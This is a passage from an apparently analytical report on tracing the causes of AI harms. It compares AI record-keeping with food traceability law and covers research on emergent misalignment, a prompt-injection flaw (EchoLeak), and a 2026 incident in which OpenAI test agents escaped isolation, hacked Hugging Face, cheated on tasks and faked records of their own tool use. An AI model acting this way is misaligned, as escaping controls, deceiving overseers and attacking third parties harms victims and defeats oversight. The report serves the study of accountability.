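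The experiments also help to distinguish whether fine-tuning removed a safeguard or brought out a latent tendency. The erosion of earlier safety training, the explanation proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, can't fully account for the effect. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion may still contribute, because when they used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, the models without this safety training became substantially more misaligned than the others.

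Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned without any training on bad advice, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. In one of them, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than any of their fine-tuning had.

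This suggests that the base model already contained what the bad advice brought out. The base model and the advice would then both be causes, and a single wrong answer about brake pads would be unlikely to reveal where a threat came from. Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the features further upstream. They searched a million web pages as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, and those that activated the features most often told stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model wrote from these pages reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not, so a training document can closely match a behaviour without being enough to cause it.

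Later studies suggest caution about the size and stability of the effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. Among coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. The paper compares these rates with the 4.0% an earlier study reported for explicitly misaligned code. Either screening training data for malicious content would miss some causes of misalignment, or the usual test also detects something other than malice.

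*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the data, such as answer length, could change the result. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of that effect came from a difference in length. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, so a vendor that retrains its model after a complaint could erase the evidence.

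### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Fine-tuning data can also carry a trait that no reader would find in it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model with a preference for one animal wrote training data, and the researchers removed any mention of the animal. In one version the data were sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them acquired the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports this kind of transfer, called subliminal learning, in eight more kinds of training task, with teacher and student built on the same model.

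Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between independently trained models, which suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. In the table, a run counts as a clear transfer if the student's preference was stronger than every control's.

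| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require shared weights, but they make it far stronger when the student learns from number sequences. When the student learned from the teacher's full word probabilities instead of its text, models with the same base had no consistent advantage.

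The result complicates both base-versus-fine-tune tests. Suppose another AI model wrote the vendor's practice letters, and it shares a base with the clinic's model. Running the base model alone would show no fault. Training an unrelated base model on the letters would probably show little or none, and someone reading the letters would find nothing wrong with them. An investigator might record the fault as an unexplained interaction when it came from the model that wrote the letters. An ancestry test might also miss that model, so she would have to ask the vendor where the letters came from.

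Searching for the training examples responsible may not help in such a case. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, so no individual sequence carried the preference. In OLMo, only 5 to 36% remained, so the signal depended more on the sequences themselves. All these experiments tested preferences for things like animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models, and it is uncertain whether a dosing error would spread in the same way.

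### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known public case of this kind, a single company had access to everything. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and within days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and sometimes encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

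OpenAI routinely tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some conversations, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

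The new model had done well in automated tests and a small group of users had liked it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so a change that increased it slightly could have looked like an improvement on every measure the company used.

Restoring the old version showed that the update as a whole was responsible, but not which part. To find out, OpenAI could have trained a version with each combination of changes and measured sycophancy in all of them. In its account, published four days after the rollback began, the company mentioned no such experiment and offered only an early assessment that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. Ezell and colleagues cite the case as one where the cause wasn't obvious even to the developer. Outsiders couldn't have run the experiment, because they had no way to switch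 off the thumbs-up signal and could at most have compared the two finished versions.

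## The records that attribution depends on

OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had kept the previous version. Most tests of an AI system also depend on something that somebody saved before the harm came to light. A replay needs the original context, and a comparison of clinics needs a list of the components in each clinic's AI system. Food investigators have long had this problem. In the British salad outbreak, they couldn't identify the producer because one wholesaler's batch records were missing. The United States has a rule meant to close such gaps in food records, but no business has had to follow it yet.

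### The food traceability rule

The FDA published the Food Traceability Rule in November 2022. It applies to businesses that make, process, pack or hold certain higher-risk foods, at every stage of the supply chain from the farm to the shop or restaurant.

The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* lists seven critical tracking events, the points at which a business must make a record: harvesting, cooling, first packing, first receipt on land of food from a fishing boat, shipping, receiving, and transformation. Transformation means changing a food or its packaging, for example by mixing or repacking it. Each event has its own key data elements, the facts the business must record, such as the product, quantity, and locations involved.

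A traceability lot code links these records. The business that first packs a vegetable gives each lot a code, and every later business must keep the code and pass it on, along with information about who assigned it. A distributor that only stores and ships the food normally can't replace the code, but a processor that mixes several lots into a salad must assign a new one. A shop's records should therefore lead directly to the last business that packed or transformed the food, however many warehouses it passed through.

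A business must produce these records within 24 hours of an FDA request, unless the agency agrees to more time. During an outbreak, the business may also have to supply a sortable spreadsheet. Each business must keep a written plan explaining how it assigns lot codes and where it stores its records, and most farms growing these foods need a map with the coordinates of every field. Without lot codes, the romaine investigators needed days or weeks to map a supply chain.

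### Why enforcement will wait until 2028

Businesses were supposed to comply with the FDA's food traceability rule by 20 January 2026. In August 2025, the FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) proposed moving the date to 20 July 2028. Congress then directed the agency not to enforce the rule before that date, and the FDA says it will follow that direction.

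It is less clear whether the official compliance date has changed. *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (Marler, 2026) says the FDA moved it by regulation in August 2025, but the document from that month is only a proposal. *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*, an FDA paper for a June 2026 meeting, still called the extension "proposed". The ban on enforcement comes from Section 780 of a spending law, and the current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the section.

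The FDA proposed the delay because very few businesses expected to be ready. Many did not routinely record or share the required facts, and their computer systems often couldn't exchange data. Distributors had trouble getting lot codes from suppliers and passing them to shops at a reasonable cost. Even well-prepared businesses depended on partners who were not ready.

The agency also argued that partial compliance would achieve little. Its investigations usually start at the shop, and if one supplier fails to pass the codes on, the codes never reach the shop. It rejected a staged introduction for the same reason. By its central estimate, the delay would save businesses about $800 million over 20 years but reduce benefits by about $1.3 billion. Both figures are very uncertain, with ranges from around $100 million or less to more than $3 billion.

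Section 780 also directs the FDA to look for more flexible ways to track lots. Warehouses often receive pallets of mixed lots and mix them further as they fill orders. Some operators say they would have to scan every case to know exactly what they had shipped. The FDA has asked whether they could instead record a "reasonable range" of possible lot codes. Another option is to infer the likely codes from the order in which staff pick stock, and to list other lots that might be in the shipment. *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026) reported in October on new draft guidance that would reduce the duties of certain food businesses.

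Marler, a lawyer for outbreak victims, objects that the lot code is the only part of the rule that makes a traceback faster. He points to a *Cyclospora* outbreak in the summer of 2026, when the parasite sickened more than 20,000 people who had eaten lettuce at Taco Bell. The traceback took weeks, and he blames much of the delay on missing lot codes. He represents many of the patients and says only that the records "likely" lacked the codes, so the case is suggestive at best. But his general point about ranges is sound, because if a warehouse lists five possible lots from five farms, investigators have to visit all five.

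Many AI logs identify only a range of possible configurations. If a clinic records only the name of the model it requested, the record could refer to any configuration served under that name, and there could be dozens or hundreds of them.

### The equivalent records for an AI system

The table below applies the same approach to AI. It is original to this report, not an official standard. Each row is an event that can change what a system does, except the last, which is an occasion when the system acts.

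| Event | What to record | Who holds it | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | Version identifier, date, training stages and data sources, test results; a saved copy of the weights | Base model's provider | Did the model make this error before anyone adapted it? |
| Fine-tune | Parent model's identifier, training examples and where they came from, settings, random seed | Vendor that trained it | Did the new training data cause the error, or did they bring out a weakness in the base model? |
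| Merge or compression | Identifiers of all parent models, method, numerical precision, new identifier | Whoever made the new version, often the host | Did the error come from another parent, or from the lower precision? |
| Index update | Documents added, changed or removed, including an agent's saved notes; author, date, source, search settings | Deployer | Which documents could the system find that day, and who put them there? |
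| Prompt change | Old and new text, author, date, reason | Deployer; provider for its own instructions | Did the errors start with the new wording? |
| Deployment | Every component and its version, filters, tool permissions, serving software, start and end dates | Deployer and host | What do the affected systems share that the unaffected ones lack? |
| Single call | Time, full context, settings, tool results, output before and after filtering, version and server that answered | Deployer for most of it; host for version and server | Which component, or which combination, produced this output? |

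The food rule has no counterpart to the last row. It doesn't require a shop to record which customer bought which lettuce, so food investigators rely on receipts and patients' memories. A patient with a wrong discharge page can show the page, but only the clinic or its suppliers can say what the model received before writing it.

The version identifier serves as the lot code. Anyone who changes the weights should assign a new identifier and record the old one as its parent, while a host that serves an unchanged copy should keep the existing identifier. For example, if a vendor releases fine-tune F12 and a cloud host compresses it to save memory, the host should give the compressed version its own identifier, such as Q3, and list F12 as its parent. Suppose 21 clinics use the product and 9 of them find dose errors (the figures are invented). If the host has kept the name F12, an investigator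 sees only that 9 of 21 clinics that appear to use the same model have a problem. With separate identifiers, she might find that all 9 use Q3 and the other 12 use the original, and she would examine the compression first.

The FDA's warning about broken chains applies here too. If five organisations each have a 90% chance of keeping the right record, independently of one another, the chance of a complete trace is

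0.9⁵ = 0.59.

At 70% each, it falls to 17%. The prospects for AI are somewhat better than this, because a test of inherited behaviour can sometimes identify a fine-tuned model's base model when the paperwork is missing, although no test can recover a lost context.

Many AI records are also useful on their own. A clinic that keeps its old prompts can check whether errors began with a change in wording, even if its suppliers kept no records. The FDA's case against a staged introduction is therefore weaker for AI. A regulator could start with records of deployers' own changes while suppliers agree on identifiers.

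Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, to show what outsiders can't learn without such records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories described the attack, so outsiders could tell that the filters had missed the email and that the model had followed its instructions. To learn why, and whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, they would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning, and a history of changes to the filters. In the table, the filter history is a deployment record, and the others are records of the single call.

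The same paper recommends logging the inputs and outputs of each component separately. In the clinic, this would show whether the model wrote the wrong dose or later code changed a correct one. For tools, the paper also recommends logging any errors and the state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket. A record of the agent's request alone wouldn't show that the basket already had items in it.

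### Which evidence disappears first

After an incident, an investigator should first secure the evidence that will vanish soonest. Digital forensics has long had an "order of volatility" for ordinary computers, starting with the processor and memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-level version for AI systems.

| Level | Evidence | Prospects of recovery |
|---|---|---|
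| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's internal activity on the chip | The next request, or even the same one, may overwrite it; recovery usually needs special equipment or software in place beforehand |
| 2 | The assembled context | Lost with the request unless somebody logs or intercepts it |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | Recoverable only if capture was running |
| 4 | Host memory, including the agent software's working state | Possible in principle, but current tools handle AI software poorly |
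| 5 | Serving logs | Usually recoverable if logging was on |
| 6 | Retrieval data and their index | Recoverable, but they keep changing |
| 7 | Agent traces and memory | Recoverable if the agent's software saved them |
| 8 | Weights and saved training checkpoints | Stable, but only their holder has them |
| 9 | Training data, training process and lineage | Most stable, and often still with the original developer |

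In the tenfold-dose case, the patient returns after four days. By then the first four levels are gone, except for whatever the clinic or its host logged. The investigator should export the logs and then freeze the document collection and the assistant's memory, because staff may already be correcting the outdated protocol. She should also ask the vendor and host to keep their copies of the model.

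Evidence about causes tends to be either short-lived or out of reach. The clinic could have captured the context but may not have done so in time. The training data will probably survive, but the companies that hold it have little reason to volunteer it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion between volatility and reachability. As a result, the party that first discovers a harm often has the least access to evidence of its cause.

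The order is best treated as a default, since deletion schedules can matter more than the type of evidence. An assistant's memory (level 7) may change with every patient, while the clinic updates its protocols (level 6) once a month. A provider may withdraw a model within days of an incident, while the clinic keeps its logs for years. Before following the list, an investigator should find out when each organisation will next delete or overwrite evidence. The paper describes its examination procedure as a first scaffold that nobody has yet tested on a collection of real cases.

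### Proving which version produced an output

Even a complete log may not identify the model, because the clinic can record only the name the host reports. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. An outside regulator saves the transcripts and the reported version, then learns that the provider has since updated the model. The regulator can test the new version but can't show that the old one would have behaved the same way.

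Their remedy is version attestation. They define it as a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context behind it. They regard this as a missing capability and leave the mechanism open. One possible design would use hashes:

1. The host hashes the weights, the settings, the context and the output of a call.
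2. It adds the time, signs the hashes with a private digital key, and returns the signature with the answer.
3. The clinic stores the signature with the page. It adds its own signed hashes of the documents and scaffolding, which the host can't see in full.
4. If a dispute arises, an investigator hashes the surviving files and compares the results.

A host could record a signed hash of the model's weights without revealing the weights at that point, and nobody could later substitute a different model without changing the hash. But the signature proves only what the host claimed when it signed. A host that had compressed the model could still sign the hash of the uncompressed one. Some chips can sign a statement of the software loaded on them, which makes such a false claim harder. Testing the model's behaviour when the record is made would be another check.

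Attestation also doesn't preserve the model. If the provider signs a hash in March and deletes the weights in June, an investigator will know which model was involved but won't be able to test it. Keeping a copy of a moderately sized model is fairly cheap. At two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and twelve versions would need about 1.7 terabytes.

### Which records already exist

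Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models, lets uploaders name the model theirs derives from and specify whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy. A merge can list several parents. These entries help to fill the fine-tune row and the merge or compression row. But many uploaders leave this optional field blank, so an empty entry doesn't mean that a model has no parent. A completed entry normally gives the parent's name but not the revision the uploader used. It may also be wrong, as was the documentation for the Pythia model whose training data apparently still contained duplicates.

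A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An AI bill of materials can cover model release, fine-tuning, compression and deployment, and bills collected from many clinics would supply most of what a case-control study needs. But each bill describes the system on a single date, and it soon becomes outdated unless the clinic issues a new one whenever it edits a prompt or a document. It also doesn't record individual calls.

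Model signing makes some of these entries harder to falsify. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of its signing tool in 2025. A developer uses it to hash all of a model's files and sign the result, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the files are unchanged. This gives released, fine-tuned and compressed models a reliable identifier, but it doesn't reveal what data the developer used or whether the model is safe. Customers who use a model through an API never receive the files, so they can't check them.

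OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines common names for the details of individual calls to language models and agents. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which would help a clinic notice when a host answers with a different model. It can also record settings and tool calls. A common format lets investigators combine logs from several companies without working out what each company means by "model" or "session". But the standard treats prompts and outputs as sensitive and advises software makers not to capture them by default. A clinic could therefore have a correctly formatted log of every call but no record of the wrong dose or the document it came from.

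None of these tools covers index updates or prompt changes well, but general software can do much of the tracking. Programmers already use version control to record who changed which line of code and when, and a clinic could keep its prompts in the same system. Documents need more care, because staff often replace a file under the same name. Ideally, the collection keeps old versions and the log of each call records which version the call used.

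Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep a change log for each model version, covering new training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding. An outside investigator could use the log to list the changes that might have caused a harm.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to keep such records, mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise it, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and reconstruct how the system worked. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly those on data protection, provide otherwise. Each organisation has to keep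 only the logs under its control.

Article 12 concerns single calls, while the documentation covers parts of model release, fine-tuning and deployment. The Act doesn't require a complete record in any of these rows. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 states what the logs must make possible without listing their contents. It sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A company could therefore log every call without saving the full context. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the Act points towards version attestation but doesn't define how to do it.

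These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

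These rules would probably cover the discharge assistant only if it counted as a medical device, and then not before August 2028. If it counted as ordinary office software, the clinic might have no duty under Article 12, even though the assistant's pages tell patients how much of a blood thinner to take.

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. Providers must document how the models were trained and tested, and give certain information to businesses that build on them. These requirements help fill the model release row, but they don't give a clinic the weights or a record of which version answered its request.

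### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is seldom the main obstacle. Suppose a company handles a million calls a day and saves 32 kilobytes for each, enough for about 8,000 tokens of English text. Over six months, or 182 days, it would accumulate

1,000,000 × 32 KB × 182 ≈ 5.8 terabytes.

At a typical recent cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the full six months of logs would cost about $120 a month. A clinic that prints 200 pages a day would need just over one gigabyte.

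Agents produce much more text, partly because their software sends the earlier conversation back to the model at every step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 4 kilobytes, saving the full context every time takes

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 5,100 kilobytes.

Saving only what is new at each step takes 200 kilobytes. The company can rebuild each context from these records, as long as it also records anything the software removed or shortened.

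Privacy is a harder problem. The clinic's logs would duplicate part of the patient record, including diagnoses, prescriptions and doctors' notes, and a thief or a curious employee could read them. European data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Suppliers have trade secrets to protect, since a log may reveal a vendor's system prompt and a training record may reveal which datasets made its product better than a rival's.

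A company can reduce the risk by saving hashes instead of text. If the clinic hashes each leaflet it gives the model, an investigator can later check whether the publisher's copy is the same leaflet. But she can't recover text from a hash, so if the prescription's hash doesn't match, she won't know whether the dose changed or somebody added a space. Hashing also doesn't make short records anonymous. With a million patients and 1,000 possible prescriptions there are a billion combinations, and a modern graphics chip could try them all within seconds. The clinic would have to add a secret random value to each record before hashing it, and then keep that value safe for as long as anyone might need to check the record.

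Redaction keeps more of the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports while the company keeps the complete version. The clinic could replace the patient's name and leave the drugs and doses, but an unusual combination of illnesses can still identify someone. Redaction can also affect a replay, because the model would receive slightly different text. Software that removes numbers as a precaution might delete the dose.

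Restricted access avoids altering the evidence. The company keeps complete logs, and only approved investigators see them, perhaps on its premises. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose secure programs that could also let investigators test the model through a special interface. But other experts can't check the findings, and each investigation takes time to arrange. Those drawbacks may be acceptable when investigating a serious injury to one patient. Restricted access would work poorly for spotting a common fault early, because somebody would have to compare small incidents at dozens of clinics before anyone considered them serious.

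Keeping logs for only a short time limits how much a thief could steal at once. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, even before an incident occurs.

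Keeping records for 30 days would be enough for the patient who returns after four days, if the clinic tells its suppliers promptly. Other harms take longer to surface. In Abraham and colleagues' study of self-driving incidents, public reports came an average of 170 days after the event. If delays followed an exponential distribution with that average, 84% would exceed 30 days and 34% would exceed six months. Companies may learn of an incident well before it appears in a public database, so these figures probably overstate how often records would be lost. But a short retention period also erases records of older causes of recent harms, such as the March conversation that led to a note the assistant uses in May.

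The best retention period therefore differs from row to row. A clinic can keep years of prompt changes, version identifiers and component lists in a few megabytes each, usually without any patient data, so it has little reason to delete them on the same schedule as conversations. A vendor's training letters are as sensitive as the calls, but the vendor may have to keep them under restricted access for as long as anyone uses the model.

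A company could also keep a small random sample of calls for longer, which would help it compare two versions months later. A 1% sample of a million daily calls contains 10,000, more than the roughly 7,800 needed to distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand from three in a thousand. But there is a 99% chance that the sample doesn't include the call that produced a particular patient's page.

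Some customers pay for or negotiate agreements under which the provider stores nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered these zero-retention agreements to approved customers in 2025. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible and suggest strict limits on who qualifies. A clinic with such an agreement can still save the context it sends and the answer it receives, but not a record of what happened on the provider's servers. If a routing error sent the request to a faulty machine, the clinic's log would show only that it submitted a correct prescription and received a wrong dose.

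## Access to the evidence and legal responsibility

People can use good records only if they have access to them. After the tenfold dose, the patient has a printed page, the clinic has its logs, the vendor has its training letters and the base model's provider has the weights. Each could investigate the error and reach a different conclusion, and a court may have to decide who pays before anyone has a full account of the cause.

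### Three kinds of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by the evidence an investigator can obtain. White-box access means having the model's weights, its training data and details of how its developer trained it. Grey-box access covers the deployment, including logs, prompts, retrieval data and tool calls, but not the base model's weights or training data. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. These categories apply whoever the investigator is, so a regulator that obtained the weights and training data would have white-box access. Many real cases fall between categories, for example when a firm has the logs but not the system prompt.

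In a hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes a transaction that nobody authorised. Three parties investigate the possible causes, which include corrupted fine-tuning data, a false document, hidden instructions in a prompt, a model update and weak checks on the payment tool.

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
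|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | White-box | Training-data attribution links the steering to corrupted fine-tuning examples | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the payment checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

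The regulator had to test a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and the provider had meanwhile updated the original. In its incident report to the authorities, the firm gives a confidence level for each claim instead of one for the whole report.

The "High" rating for the provider's finding looks generous. In the experiments described earlier, methods for tracing a learned fact to its training documents often failed, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat such methods as indicators, not automatic proof. The provider could strengthen its case by retraining the model without the suspect examples. It also has an interest in the answer, because corrupted data suggests an outside attacker, while a failure to check the data would be its own fault. Nobody else in the example can test its finding. A report should therefore state who could check each claim as well as how much evidence supports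 it.

### Why the people harmed see the least

The evidence that lasts longest, such as weights and training data, usually stays with the company that made it. The injured patient normally has no contract with the base model's provider and may not know its name. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, there is also no standard procedure for asking a provider to disclose evidence. Short-lived evidence, such as the context, is held closer to the patient but is no easier for her to get.

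In a long supply chain, though, no company has white-box access to every part. The provider can examine its model's weights but can't see the clinic's outdated protocol. If that protocol and the instruction to avoid decimals together caused the error, the clinic holds the most useful evidence, and the provider could study its model for months without finding the cause. The provider's evidence matters most when the fault arose in training.

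### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face investigated first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company used AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the log because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open model on its own computers. It also hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. The company could describe the attack in detail but did not know which model had carried it out.

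OpenAI did not know either. It says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

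OpenAI had the weights, the transcripts and its own staff's records. It asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, and it invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, a broader search brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an improvised message board the agents had used to coordinate, and it interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

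METR had far more access than a typical outsider gets, but not white-box access. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that drove about 95% of the agents involved, so METR couldn't query it or run a controlled replay. For example, METR concluded that impossible test tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat, but it couldn't test that explanation by giving the same model only solvable tasks.

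The records also had gaps. METR estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own tool use. The fakes that METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones. To review so much text, METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught these agents making errors and acknowledged that they might also have misled it.

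OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and it and METR agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had occurred, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI says in its own report that the safeguards in those products would have detected the incident. METR thought one of them, a filter for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit.

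Public authorities can use subpoenas and court orders to obtain more evidence, including internal messages about decisions that METR had agreed not to examine. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and California had done so by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). California then sued, blaming a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) and asking a court to order changes (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging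 Face hack*).

### What companies must report

OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Mission Local reported that an official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law may not apply. The law lists four kinds of incident, and laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three kinds require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a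 company may need to investigate an incident to learn whether it meets these conditions, even though reporting is meant to produce that information.

The order of events supports them. When they wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR reported on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. The state had reached its view before the outside investigators published their evidence. That evidence might not have changed the state's view, because the incident would still have had to show a greater risk of catastrophe.

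GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from an AI policy research organisation, criticises the European rules too. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, but those rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

- Require reports of near misses.
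- Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.
- Require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.
- Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons.

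METR's experience strengthens the case for independent investigations. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced its judgement when it was drafting and negotiating redactions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this. The safe harbour is harder to design. Protection from a regulator's fine may persuade a company to report early, but if it also blocked victims' claims, victims would lose compensation because the company had reported. OpenAI now wants a stronger law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

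None of the state laws would normally cover one wrong dose at a clinic. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is usually due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 if somebody died. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, and if it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

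Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Otherwise, a vendor could erase the fault by retraining its fine-tune overnight. These rules depend on the high-risk regime, which the EU has postponed. If the discharge assistant counted as a medical device, the clinic's incident would mostly fall under the separate reporting rules for devices.

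### Product liability in Europe

Contributing to a harm doesn't automatically create legal liability. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in another company's software, the test's creators had unintentionally included impossible tasks, and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses. The attack might have failed if any one of these had been absent, but California has sued OpenAI, which ran the tests and could have stopped them.

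The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

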